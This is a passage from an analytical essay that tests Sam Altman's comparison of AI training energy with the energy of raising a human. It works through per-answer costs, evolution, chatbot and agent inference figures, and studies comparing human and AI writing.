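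OpenAI's disclosures about its total computing capacity allow a separate rough check. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled during 2025, from about 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW, and the company divided its computing that year about evenly between research and development and serving users. If capacity averaged a little over 1 GW, the research and development half used something like 4 to 5 TWh that year, about as much energy as raising 250,000 people. The true figure may be lower, since capacity is the most a data centre can draw, not its average draw.

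None of these figures includes the energy used to make the chips. Patterson and colleagues count only the energy of running the computers, and there seems to be no good public estimate of manufacturing energy for a leading model. The closest substitute is a carbon estimate for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. In a 2022 paper quoted by the emissions-measurement company Scope3, Sasha Luccioni and two co-authors estimated that the final training emitted 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent from the power used directly in computing, and 50.5 tonnes with equipment manufacture and other processes included.

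The larger figure includes the electricity that the computers used while idle, as well as their manufacture. Manufacture also accounts for an unusually large share of BLOOM's carbon emissions because its developers trained it in France, where nuclear power keeps the emissions from electricity low. The larger figure therefore doesn't mean that manufacture doubles the energy of a run.

Training energy also adds up because a developer may replace a leading model within a year or two, whereas a person can use one upbringing for a whole career. The replacement usually takes more computation, since the amount used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Developers can avoid some of this by training an existing model further instead of starting again. But at the current rate of replacement, a service that runs for 40 years,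 as a human career might, would need many training runs.

### Spreading the cost over use

In the comparisons so far, training a model takes far more energy than raising a human. The comparison changes when the training energy is divided by the work the model does afterward, as in the fuller version of Altman's test. If copies of Llama 3.1 405B give a trillion answers in total, the 21.6 GWh used to train it comes to about 0.02 Wh per answer.

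Nobody knows how many answers Llama has given, because anyone can download it and run it privately. But a trillion is realistic for a very popular chatbot. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*. If each asked 20 questions a week, ChatGPT would give a trillion answers in about a year.

For a person, the natural unit of output is a minute of work. Forty years at 2,000 hours a year is 4.8 million minutes, so an upbringing that takes 17.5 MWh comes to about 3.6 Wh per working minute. If one answer from Llama replaced one minute of a person's work, the person's training energy for that minute would be nearly 170 times the model's for that answer.

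This reversal happens because a model can be copied. Once Meta has trained Llama, a second copy needs another set of chips but no further training, and thousands of copies can work at the same time. Meta makes a similar point on the model card, saying that others won't have to use the training energy again because it has released the models openly. People can pass on what they know only by teaching someone else, whose upbringing also took energy. A trillion minutes of human work would take about 208,000 careers, and raising that many people would use about 3,600 GWh. By the same arithmetic, the energy used in Llama's final training run breaks even with that of human upbringings once its copies have done as much work as about 1,200 people do in their careers.

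The result for the model depends mostly on how popular it is and how much of its development one counts:

| Energy counted | Per answer, over 10 billion answers | Per answer, over a trillion answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, chips only (21.6 GWh) | 2.2 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with Epoch AI's corrections (39 GWh) | 3.9 Wh | 0.04 Wh |
| Grok 4, final run (310 GWh) | 31 Wh | 0.3 Wh |
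| Grok 4, with ten times the final run for all development (3,100 GWh) | 310 Wh | 3.1 Wh |

The human figure also depends on what is counted. Counting only the brain's 3.5 MWh reduces it to 0.7 Wh a minute, and counting the fuel used to produce an American diet raises it to about 40 Wh. One could also object that an upbringing prepares a person for much more than paid work. Spreading the 17.5 MWh over every waking minute of 60 adult years gives about 0.8 Wh a minute.

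Under most combinations of these assumptions, a model that gives a trillion answers needs less training energy per answer than a person, often by a factor of ten or more. With only ten billion answers, it often needs more. Grok 4, counting all its development, needs 3.1 Wh per answer even after a trillion answers, which is about the same as the standard human figure. An unpopular model that its developer soon replaces could easily need more training energy per answer than a person does.

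The 0.02 Wh calculated from Llama's final run is probably much too low for ChatGPT. OpenAI's even split in 2025 suggests that research and development used about as much energy as running its models for users. If each answer accounts for a proportional share of development, that would add about 0.34 Wh to Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for an average query, for a total of about 0.68 Wh. Ostrovsky gives a similar estimate of 0.6 Wh, including a share of development, for a 100-word message to a free chatbot.

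Dividing all the energy OpenAI used for research and development in 2025, 4 to 5 TWh, by a trillion chatbot answers gives 4 to 5 Wh per answer, more than the 3.6 Wh for a minute of human work. This overstates the energy per answer, because OpenAI's models also write code and generate images and video, and some of the research will benefit later models. But it shows how much the favourable result depends on leaving out research energy or spreading it over many uses.

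The figure of 3.6 Wh a minute is a fair answer to Altman's complaint that people forget the energy it takes to train a human. But asking ChatGPT instead of a person wouldn't save that energy, because the person would have eaten the food as a child anyway.

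## Whether evolution belongs in the bill

Altman's analogy includes both a person's own 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people it took "to produce you", in Quiroz-Gutierrez's transcription. The food those people ate comes to about 320 MWh for each person alive today, some 18 times the 17.5 MWh in one person's first 20 years of food. Even with that added, a person's total is far below the energy used in a leading model's training run, and there are good reasons not to add it. Altman's better point is that a newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure that a model must learn from data.

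### The food of 100 billion people

Altman's headcount is about right. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organisation, estimates in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, and projects a total of about 121 billion by 2050. PRB multiplies rough population figures by assumed birth rates for each period since 190,000 BCE.

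No demographic data exist for more than 99% of that time, so the total is very uncertain. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* used older PRB figures, which begin only 50,000 years ago. It got 93 billion by one method and over 140 billion by a simpler one. PRB's current figure for births between 50,000 and 8000 BCE also seems too low. Its table lists 1.1 billion, but even a population of two million, the smallest it gives for that period, would have had 6.7 billion births at the table's assumed birth rate.

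With Altman's round number, 30 years of life each and the usual 100 W for a human body, the sum is:

100 billion people × 30 years × 8,766 hours a year × 100 W ≈ 2.6 million TWh

2.6 million TWh ÷ 8.2 billion living people ≈ 320 MWh each

Thirty years is probably too long. According to PRB, life expectancy at birth averaged only about 10 years for most of human history. A better average comes from PRB's table. Dividing the births in a period by the birth rate gives the total years people lived in it. For the years since 1900, when birth rates changed quickly, multiplying the average population by the length of the period is safer. Across all periods, the total is about two trillion years of human life, or 17 years per birth.

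| Assumption | Total | Share per living person | Upbringings at 17.5 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion people, 30 years each | 2.6 million TWh | 320 MWh | 18 |
| 117 billion people, 30 years each | 3.1 million TWh | 375 MWh | 21 |
| 117 billion people, 17 years each | 1.8 million TWh | 220 MWh | 12 |
| 117 billion people, 10 years each | 1.0 million TWh | 125 MWh | 7 |

The lower rows are still a little high, because populations in which most people die young contain many small children, who use much less than 100 W. But the table covers only food. Including firewood, coal, oil and other fuels would raise the total to something like 10 million TWh, more than half of it used since 1950.

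None of the shares in the table would change the comparison with AI training. Even with the largest share, 375 MWh, a person's total is about 390 MWh, less than a third of the energy used to train GPT-3 and under 2% of that used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

### The animals before them

If evolution is included, it is hard to justify starting with the first humans, because Altman's example was learning not to get eaten by predators, and animals were doing that long before people existed. In *A critique of pure learning*, a paper on what AI could take from animal brains, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) notes that mice have an innate defensive reaction to looming shapes. The basic organisation of the neocortex, which supports much of human intelligence, dates from the first placental mammals about 100 million years ago, while modern humans appeared only in the last few hundred thousand years.

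Plants capture nearly all the energy that land animals live on, so photosynthesis sets an upper limit on the earlier part of the bill. Kleidon (2022), in *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?*, estimates that land plants take up about 123 billion tonnes of carbon a year or slightly more, and that each gram of carbon in a carbohydrate holds about 39 kJ of energy. That is 152 trillion watts, or 1.3 million TWh a year. The food that 100 billion people ate over 30 years each therefore held about as much energy as land plants capture in two years.

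At the same rate, 100 million years of photosynthesis comes to about 130 trillion TWh. Each living person's share would be 16,000 TWh, which is roughly half the electricity the world now generates in a year and more than 900 million times the energy of raising one person. Counting from the origin of life would make that share larger still, perhaps by a factor of ten to a hundred.

Most of that energy had nothing to do with human brains. Plants use about half of it themselves, and much of the rest feeds insects, fungi and bacteria. Counting only the direct ancestors of humans would leave out part of the process Altman was describing, because natural selection also depends on the animals that died without offspring. There doesn't seem to be a principled cutoff between a few hundred megawatt-hours and 16 billion.

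### A past cost with many heirs

The 320 MWh figure is an average, a share of the energy evolution has already used. A child born today adds nothing to that total, whatever it is, so someone deciding whether to have a child, or whether to give a job to a person or a machine, can ignore this energy.

A finished training run, like human evolution, is in the past, so a defender of Altman could fairly argue for comparing only the energy that a trained model and a person each use to answer a question, as Altman wanted. But AI companies keep starting new training runs and can choose to make those smaller or skip them, while no one can change how much energy evolution used.

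The share also depends on how many people the total is divided among. Dividing 2.6 million TWh among everyone alive today gives 320 MWh each. Dividing it among only the roughly 135 million children born in a year gives about 19,500 MWh each, nearly as much as Llama's final run. Dividing it among the living and another 100 billion people who may live in the future gives about 24 MWh each. Altman's phrase "to produce you" could also mean that each person needed the whole 2.6 million TWh, but adding up that figure for everyone alive would count the same food eight billion times.

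The method also gives strange results for the past. By PRB's figures, about 55 billion people had lived by 1 CE, when the population was about 300 million. If each lived 30 years, a person alive then would have had a share of about 4,800 MWh, 15 times the share of someone alive today. The share has fallen because the population has grown, not because it now takes less evolution to produce a person.

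The objection from Tom's Hardware, that human history should count for computers too, also applies to the text from which a model learns, since people wrote it. If *H* is the energy of human history, *U* the energy of an upbringing and *T* the energy of a training run, then including history on both sides gives:

(*H* + *T*) − (*H* + *U*) = *T* − *U*

Adding the same share of evolution's energy, *H*, to the person and the model doesn't change the difference between them, but it does change the ratio. Llama's final run took about 1,230 times as much energy as an upbringing. Adding 320 MWh to each side reduces this to about 65. With a large enough *H*, any two things would appear to need about the same energy, so a ratio that includes evolution gives very little information about either of them.

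This objection is stronger for some parts of the inheritance than for others. Altman mentioned escaping predators and figuring out science. People pass on science through teaching and writing, and a model gets it from the same books as a student. Instincts and the basic layout of the brain pass through genes, which a model doesn't have. Engineers have copied a little of that layout. Zador points out that the structure of the visual cortex partly inspired convolutional networks, a design for recognising images. But a model's parameters are usually random numbers when training starts, whereas a child is born with a working brain.

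### What a newborn starts with

Altman's argument is strongest if one sets aside the 100 billion people and looks at what a baby can do. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is not learned. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, though they have to learn which face belongs to whom.

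Zador describes two nested processes that shape an animal's brain. Evolution, the outer process, adjusts the genome over many generations, and learning, the inner one, adjusts a single brain over a lifetime. An artificial network has to get the results of both from its training data. Zador therefore suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for its training as "supervised learning", the usual term for learning from labelled examples.

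On this view, childhood resembles fine-tuning, a shorter stage in which developers adapt a model that has already learned most of what it knows. Foxxe Labs makes the same comparison, describing childhood as a finishing step that uses little energy. Comparing the child's 17.5 MWh with a whole training run therefore unfairly favors the child, because evolution did much of the child's training before the child existed. This is a more serious argument than the one Altman gave, and it doesn't require estimating how much food energy his 100 billion people consumed.

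It also helps to explain why children need so little data. Zador cites a system trained on more than ten million labelled examples to answer questions about pictures. A child would have to ask a question every second for about four months, without sleeping, to get as many. Zador wrote before today's language models, and his claim that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old's command of language is out of date. But those models learned from thousands of times more words than any child hears, as one would expect from his argument.

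One difficulty is that the genome is small. Its roughly three billion letters hold at most about 1 GB of information. Zador estimates that listing every connection in a human brain would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, hundreds of thousands of times more than the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain rather than a full list of connections.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested whether such a small set of rules could carry useful abilities. They trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits, and trained a second network, 322 times smaller, to generate the first one's connections. After they had alternated between the two, the small network could generate a large one that recognised 94% of new digits with no further training, compared with 10% for one with random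 connections and about 98% for a fully trained one. On a harder set of colour photographs, with a second network 92 times smaller than the first, the result was 76%, compared with 89% after full training.

These results make it more plausible that a genome could give a newborn a large head start, but they are weaker evidence that it makes children learn faster. In the photograph experiment, the compressed networks started ahead but then learned no faster than other networks at the same level. The structure inherited from the digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes, although the first layers from the photograph network did help with house numbers.

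Comparing a child's learning to fine-tuning has limits too. Developers who fine-tune a model start with all of its learned connections, while a child inherits only what the genome can encode. A child also has to learn an entire language, which is much more than fine-tuning usually involves.

I know of no sound way to count the energy of this head start on the child's side of the comparison.

Animals ate to stay alive, and better brains were a by-product, so no separate amount of energy went into wiring them. Evolution was also a slow, blind search, so the energy it used is a poor guide to the value of the resulting structure or to the energy a more direct search would need. Zador himself expects the artificial version to be much faster.

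### Cotra's two yardsticks

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra used both a human lifetime and evolution as benchmarks for AI training. Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, and her report tried to forecast when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution. She measured computation, in single arithmetic operations, and made no claim about energy.

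According to Epoch AI's summary, written with Cotra's feedback, she based the lifetime figure on an estimate of the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, about 10²⁷ operations. She raised this to a median of 10²⁸, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution figure, she counted computation since the first neurons, assuming that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm. This gave about 10⁴¹ operations, 100 trillion times the unadjusted lifetime figure.

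Cotra did not need to divide evolution's computation among those who inherited its results, because she was asking how much computation it might take to produce one mind. She gave little weight to either the lifetime estimate (5%) or the evolution estimate (10%), and most of the weight to estimates based on how large a neural network would have to be to match the brain. Combining them all, she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

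In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the method. He compared it with a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010. According to Alexander's 2022 post, Yudkowsky thought that Moravec had erred by ignoring training, and that the right yardstick for training lay somewhere between evolution and a childhood. That range spans about 14 powers of ten, which is too wide to be much use for a forecast or a tally of energy use.

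The forecast now looks about 20 years too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published eight days before Altman's interview, Alexander mainly blames Cotra's estimate of how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. She had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, based largely on one study of image recognition, but the actual rate was about 200%. Alexander found that the yardsticks contributed little to the error, since the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out and removing them barely changed the result. He gives the evolution figure as 10⁴⁵ operations, 10,000 times the number in Epoch AI's summary.

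## One answer from a person, one answer from a model

An ordinary chatbot answer uses about a third of a watt-hour, as much as a person's whole body uses in 12 seconds. If the whole body's energy counts, Altman's claim that AI has "probably" caught up holds for almost any question that takes thought, and the "probably" was too cautious. But the body would use nearly all of that energy anyway, because hard thinking adds very little. If only the added energy counts, a person uses less than a chatbot on any question that takes the person less than about 20 minutes. Models that reason at length and agents that write software can use tens or hundreds of times as much energy as a short answer, which also changes the result.

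### An ordinary chatbot answer

Altman published his figure of 0.34 Wh per query without explaining how OpenAI arrived at it. He did not give the length of the answer or say whether he had included cooling or idle servers. Joshi's *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact* treats the figure as one of the "curated nuggets of information" that technology companies release to control the story.

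Google gave a much fuller account in August 2025 in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) took power readings from the servers behind Google's Gemini chatbot and estimated that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the processors and memory that support them 0.06 Wh, and idle backup machines and data-centre overhead about 0.02 Wh each. Counting only the chips, and only in Google's most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 Wh.

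Google's 0.24 Wh figure leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's own device. The Kogod School of Business notes that independent experts have criticised these omissions, and recommends the study only as a starting point. The figure is also a median, so it is a fair guide to a typical question but a poor one to a difficult question. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model that serves Gemini, then reports the average for the model that handles the middle prompt when prompts are ranked by energy use. Elsworth and colleagues chose this method because a small number of energy-intensive prompts would have distorted the mean.

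Epoch AI's estimate for a typical ChatGPT query, about 0.3 Wh, came from outside the companies. It assumes that the model then behind ChatGPT, GPT-4o, used about 100 billion parameters at a time and ran on NVIDIA's H100 chips. A team at Microsoft reached nearly the same number by another route. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, started from the speed of a busy server:

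energy per answer = server power × overhead × tokens in the answer ÷ tokens the server produces per second

They ran this 10,000 times for large, openly available models, varying the length of the answer, the power and the overhead. With a median answer of 300 tokens, the median energy was 0.31 Wh, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. At typical values, the server and its cooling draw between 8 and 9 kW, so 0.31 Wh is what the whole server uses in about an eighth of a second. An answer takes much longer than that to appear, but its share of the energy is low because the server is answering many people at the same time.

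Older estimates were much higher. One from 2023 put a query at about 3 Wh. Google had put a search at 0.3 Wh in 2009, so the 2023 estimate is probably the origin of the claim that ChatGPT uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. Oviedo and colleagues conclude that widely cited estimates are 4 to 20 times too high, mostly because they leave out the savings from serving many users together. Efficiency has also improved. Google reports that its median prompt used 33 times as much energy in May 2024 as in May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh at the earlier date. A person's body uses about that much in five minutes, so a comparison with people made in early 2024 could have had a quite different result.

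### Long reasoning and agents

Many recent models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and each token takes energy. When Oviedo and colleagues raised the median output to 5,000 tokens, the median energy rose to 3.91 Wh. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, the median was 10.6 Wh. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, cites an estimate of more than 29 Wh for long prompts to the most energy-intensive models.

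Direct measurements also show that reasoning greatly increases energy use. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured the energy used by chips running 86 downloadable models on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. In 44 comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning, turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average, while the gain in accuracy varied widely between model families. One model with reasoning on used 27 times as much energy as another model that scored slightly higher with reasoning off.

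An agent is a program that lets a model work through a task in many steps, running commands, reading the results and trying again. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and that token use could differ by a factor of 30 between two runs at the same task. Energy use rises less steeply than token use because most of an agent's tokens are text it has already processed, and re-reading that text takes less energy than processing new text.

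The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated his own energy use from eight weeks of logs for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), he reports that 1,138 prompts triggered more than 14,000 model runs and used about 170 kWh. That is about 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times the energy of a median chat prompt. Because Anthropic publishes no energy figures, Hausfather converted tokens into energy using other people's methods, and he gives a range of 60 to 290 Wh per prompt. He is also an unusually heavy user. His median session used about 600 Wh, compared with another analyst's estimate of 41 Wh.

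Estimates for single programming tasks are lower. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex at 29 Wh per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 42 Wh, again by converting token counts into energy.

Most people don't use AI this way. Over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, according to Ostrovsky, and those chatbots do little reasoning. The 2025 averages probably still describe these users fairly well, but they should not be used to represent queries in general.

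### The phone-charge claim

The 1.5 iPhone charges in Goenka's question come to about 21 Wh, or 18 Wh at the roughly 12 Wh per charge implied by The Climate Brink's comparison of a coding session with phone charges. Even the discarded estimate of 3 Wh per query is only about a fifth of a charge, so an ordinary query uses far less than the claimed 1.5 charges.

Some queries do use as much energy as 1.5 phone charges. Oviedo and colleagues cite a benchmark in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote answers averaging about 11,000 tokens. The median answer took 7.45 Wh on recent chips, which they convert to 20.9 Wh on the older H100, or almost exactly 1.5 charges. One of Hausfather's prompts to a coding agent used as much energy as about 11 charges. Altman's "way, way, way less" is therefore a safe answer for the average query, but it is wrong for the most demanding uses of AI, which OpenAI also sells.

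### A question that takes five minutes

Suppose a person takes five minutes to work out which of two phone contracts is cheaper. At 100 W, the body uses 8.3 Wh in that time, about 25 times as much as an average ChatGPT query. The brain alone uses 1.7 Wh, about five times as much as the query. Adding a share of the energy used to raise the person, at 3.6 Wh a minute, brings the body's total to about 26 Wh. The model's total is about 0.7 Wh, including a share of the energy used for OpenAI's research and development.

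These figures are all averages. The extra energy a person uses for the task is far smaller, since someone who ignores the phone contracts still breathes, digests and keeps warm for those five minutes, and their brain stays nearly as active.

*The Central Governor Model of Exercise Regulation Teaches Us Precious Little*, a critique of the idea that mental effort uses up the body's fuel, reports that most of the brain's energy use continues at rest and that a demanding task may add at most 0.2 calories. If those are food calories, as seems likely, that is about 0.23 Wh. Researchers still disagree about how much energy mental effort uses. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* cites animal experiments in which mental tasks depleted glucose in particular regions of the brain. *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* argues that common methods of brain imaging would make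 no sense if thinking did not raise local energy needs. But energy use can rise clearly in one region while the brain's total, which is what matters here, changes little. A 5% rise across the whole brain, a common rough figure, would be 1 W, or 0.08 Wh in five minutes.

The model's energy also has an average and an extra part. Data centres process requests in batches. At each step the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and they do this once for the whole batch. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula, where *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* the fixed energy of each step and *m* the energy that each request adds:

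energy per token = (*mb* + *k*) / *b* = *m* + *k*/*b*

While a server has spare capacity, one more request adds only *m*, which is less than the average. Over months, companies build data centres to match demand, so the average is probably a reasonable estimate of what each request eventually adds. A person, by contrast, has only one body to sustain, however many questions they answer.

| Energy counted | Person, five minutes | Short model answer | Long reasoning answer |
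|---|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 1.7 Wh | 0.34 Wh | 3.9 Wh |
| Whole body | 8.3 Wh | 0.34 Wh | 3.9 Wh |
| Whole body and a share of upbringing, or the model and a share of its development | 26 Wh | 0.7 Wh | 7.8 Wh |
| Only the extra energy of hard thinking | 0.08 Wh | 0.34 Wh | 3.9 Wh |

A short answer from the model uses much less energy than the person's answer in the first three rows, but four times as much in the last. The long reasoning answer uses more energy than the brain alone but about half as much as the whole body. At DeepSeek-R1's 10.6 Wh instead of 3.9 Wh, it would use slightly more than the body.

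The table leaves out the person's computer, which can use more energy than either the brain or the model. A laptop that draws 75 W uses 6.3 Wh in five minutes. If typing a question to a chatbot and reading the answer take two minutes, the laptop uses 2.5 Wh and the body 3.3 Wh, on top of the model's 0.34 Wh. The average totals are then 14.6 Wh for the person working alone and about 6.2 Wh for the person with the chatbot, so the chatbot's advantage shrinks from 25 to one to a little over two to one. The laptop can also reverse the result for extra energy. If the person would switch it off after finishing, the chatbot saves three minutes of laptop use, or 3.8 Wh, far more than the query takes. If the laptop would stay on anyway, or the person works on paper, thinking unaided uses less extra energy.

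Extra energy seems the right measure for someone deciding whether to ask ChatGPT or work out the phone contracts alone, because that person's body will keep using energy either way. Average energy makes more sense for comparing brains and chips as devices for answering questions, and Altman's phrase "energy efficiency" suggests that he had this comparison in mind. On that measure he was right about short answers, but a ratio of averages is not an estimate of the energy saved by asking ChatGPT.

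### How much work an answer has to replace

Five minutes was an arbitrary choice, and the result depends heavily on it. A more general comparison is how long a person would have to work to use as much energy as the model. The figures below use 100 W for the whole body and 1 W for the extra energy of hard thinking, and exclude computers, upbringing and training.

| Use of the model | Energy | Equal to the whole body for | Equal to the extra energy of thinking for |
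|---|---|---|---|
| Average ChatGPT query (Altman) | 0.34 Wh | 12 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Long reasoning answer (Oviedo and colleagues) | 3.9 Wh | 2.3 minutes | 4 hours |
| The same, DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6 Wh | 6.4 minutes | 11 hours |
| Coding task, GPT-5.3-codex (*Toward Sustainable Agentic AI*) | 29 Wh | 18 minutes | 29 hours |
| One prompt to a coding agent (The Climate Brink) | 150 Wh | 1.5 hours | 150 hours |

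The 12 seconds covers the whole body. The brain alone takes about 61 seconds to use 0.34 Wh.

The comparison in the last column is more favorable to AI than one might expect. Even counting only the extra energy a person uses to think, a chatbot answer takes about a third as much energy as the hour of hard thought it replaces. But to break even, the agent in the bottom row would have to replace about four weeks of full-time work with one prompt. Agents may sometimes do that, but certainly not 1,138 times in eight weeks for one person.

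On the whole-body measure, each prompt to Hausfather's agent would have to replace an hour and a half of work to break even on energy. This may well be realistic for some programming and data analysis, but he also mentions using it to make axolotl-themed games with his daughter, which no one would have spent days programming by hand. On an average day, his agent used 3.0 kWh, while his body, at 100 W, used 2.4 kWh.

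### Two studies of writing

The best-known attempt to compare people and models on a real task measures carbon emissions instead of energy. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) found that AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide equivalent per page of text than a human writer.

For ChatGPT, they started with an informal online estimate of 0.38 g per query. They assumed that OpenAI would retrain the model every month, so they divided the 552 tonnes emitted in training GPT-3 among a month's queries, at 10 million a day. This added 1.84 g, for a total of 2.2 g. For the person, they took a writing speed of 300 words an hour from a magazine article about Mark Twain, so a 250-word page would take 50 minutes. They then counted 50 minutes' worth of an average resident's annual emissions, which is about 1,400 g in the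 United States (15 tonnes a year) and 180 g in India (1.9 tonnes a year).

Most of the ratio comes from the emissions attributed to the writer. The 1,400 g includes a share of the writer's driving, heating and flights, and of the emissions from making everything the writer buys. Nearly all of these emissions would have occurred even if the writer had spent the 50 minutes asleep. The figure is the emissions equivalent of the national share of energy, and it makes American writers look almost eight times as wasteful as Indian writers who write the same page at the same speed.

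A smaller number in the same study is better evidence in AI's favor, because the emissions involved might not have happened without the writing. A laptop produces about 27 g of emissions while its owner writes the page, 12 times as much as ChatGPT. The comparison is still incomplete because Tomlinson and colleagues exclude revision, on the grounds that both kinds of text need it. They also point out that, by their method, a person who spends a minute writing the prompt accounts for about 30 g, many times the model's own emissions.

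The results for pictures, a ratio of 310 to 2,900, are weaker because they depend on several guesses. Tomlinson and colleagues estimated that an illustration takes 3.2 hours by dividing the average price of a commission by an average hourly rate. They also assumed that the image generator DALL-E 2 emits as much per picture as ChatGPT does per answer, because both drew on GPT-3.

Three of the four researchers then joined Shaolei Ren, who has studied AI's water use, for a more cautious comparison. In *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) looked at a 500-word page, which takes a person 100 minutes at the same writing speed. For the writer, they counted only a share of household electricity, 0.85 kWh in the United States. The model, Llama-3-70B, used 0.020 kWh, which gives a human-to-model ratio of about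 44. In India, where homes use much less electricity, the ratio was only 3.4. If they had counted all the energy Americans consume, as the earlier study did with emissions, the American ratio would have been about 860. The ratio therefore varies by a factor of 20 within one country, depending on which energy use is attributed to the writer.

Their figure for the model now looks much too high. They started from an estimate that the chips use 8 Wh for an answer of over 350 tokens, and raised it to about 20 Wh for a full page. Oviedo and colleagues put a 300-token answer from a model of the same size at 0.09 Wh, which scales to about 0.2 Wh for the page, a hundredth as much. At that level, the model uses less energy than the writer on every measure, from the 167 Wh the body uses in 100 minutes to the roughly 1.7 Wh that hard thinking adds. A first draft of a page is about as favourable a task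 as AI could have, because models write much faster than people.

Ren and colleagues defend counting more than the energy a writer uses to write. They argue that an employer rents a portion of a person's life and pays a wage that supports the whole person, not just the calories burned in typing, and that environmental accounts should follow the same principle. This reasonably describes what it takes to maintain a workforce, but it doesn't show that a company reduces emissions by replacing a writer, because the writer will still have a home to heat. A good estimate of the saving would leave out the home and count only the energy use that would end with the job, such as fuel for commuting and heating for an office that the company closes.

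They also warned that larger models might come to use more energy than human labour, especially in India. A model still uses less energy than a person to write a single page of text. They put the Indian writer's share of electricity at 66 Wh, far more than any ordinary chatbot answer uses. However, one of Hausfather's agent prompts uses more than twice that.

Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* misses this difference. It cites the ratio of up to 1,500 to argue that the extra work agents do makes them more efficient than people. But the ratio is based on one short query per page. At the average American carbon intensity, Hausfather's 150 Wh prompt emits about 51 g, over 20 times the 2.2 g in the study. An agent that used 150 Wh to write one page would still emit less than the American writer's 1,400 g, but nearly twice as much as the writer's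 laptop.

### The energy of a word

Olin-Ammentorp avoids the problem of national averages by comparing the brain with the chips. At a conversational 200 words a minute, a 20 W brain uses about 6 joules per word. (A watt-hour is 3,600 joules.) He compared this with published benchmarks for 12 language models and found that the models used clearly less energy.

He attributes all of the brain's energy use to speech, although the brain is also seeing, hearing and regulating the body. He justifies this by arguing that a brain cannot speak without these other processes. This is a clear argument for counting average energy. The objection, as before, is that the other processes would have continued even if the person had said nothing.

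The models' lead may also be smaller than his comparison suggests. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that 300 tokens take 0.31 Wh, or 1,116 joules, including the whole server and its cooling. That is 7.4 joules a word at two tokens to a word, or about 5 joules at the ratio Ren and colleagues use, four tokens to three words. A large model in a data centre therefore uses about as much energy per word as the brain does in speech. "Caught up" describes this result better than any other in the comparison, though Altman probably did not have spoken words in mind. The brain uses far more energy per word in writing, 240 joules at 300 words an hour, because each word takes 12 seconds.

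Olin-Ammentorp emphasises that the models owe their efficiency to batching. A brain uses 6 joules a word while serving one person and responding immediately. When a model serves only one person, the whole fixed energy use *k* goes to that person's answer. In *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, Adolf (2026) calculated the energy use of a desktop computer from Apple's measurements of its new Mac Studio. A model with 27 billion parameters took up to 15 joules a token, so a 500-token answer would use about 2 Wh, six times Altman's average. That is 20 to 30 joules a word, several times what the brain needs. Adolf notes that the figure is an upper limit, since he used peak power, and that storing the parameters less precisely would cut it by a factor of three or four. Even so, the model's advantage over a person comes partly from the data centre and its many other users, and much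 of it disappears when the same kind of model runs at home.

### Answers that have to be right

None of these comparisons measures whether the person and the model did the job equally well. Tomlinson and colleagues assume that the AI's writing is good enough for its purpose. A fair test must have both do the same work to the same standard, and must count the energy spent on failed attempts.

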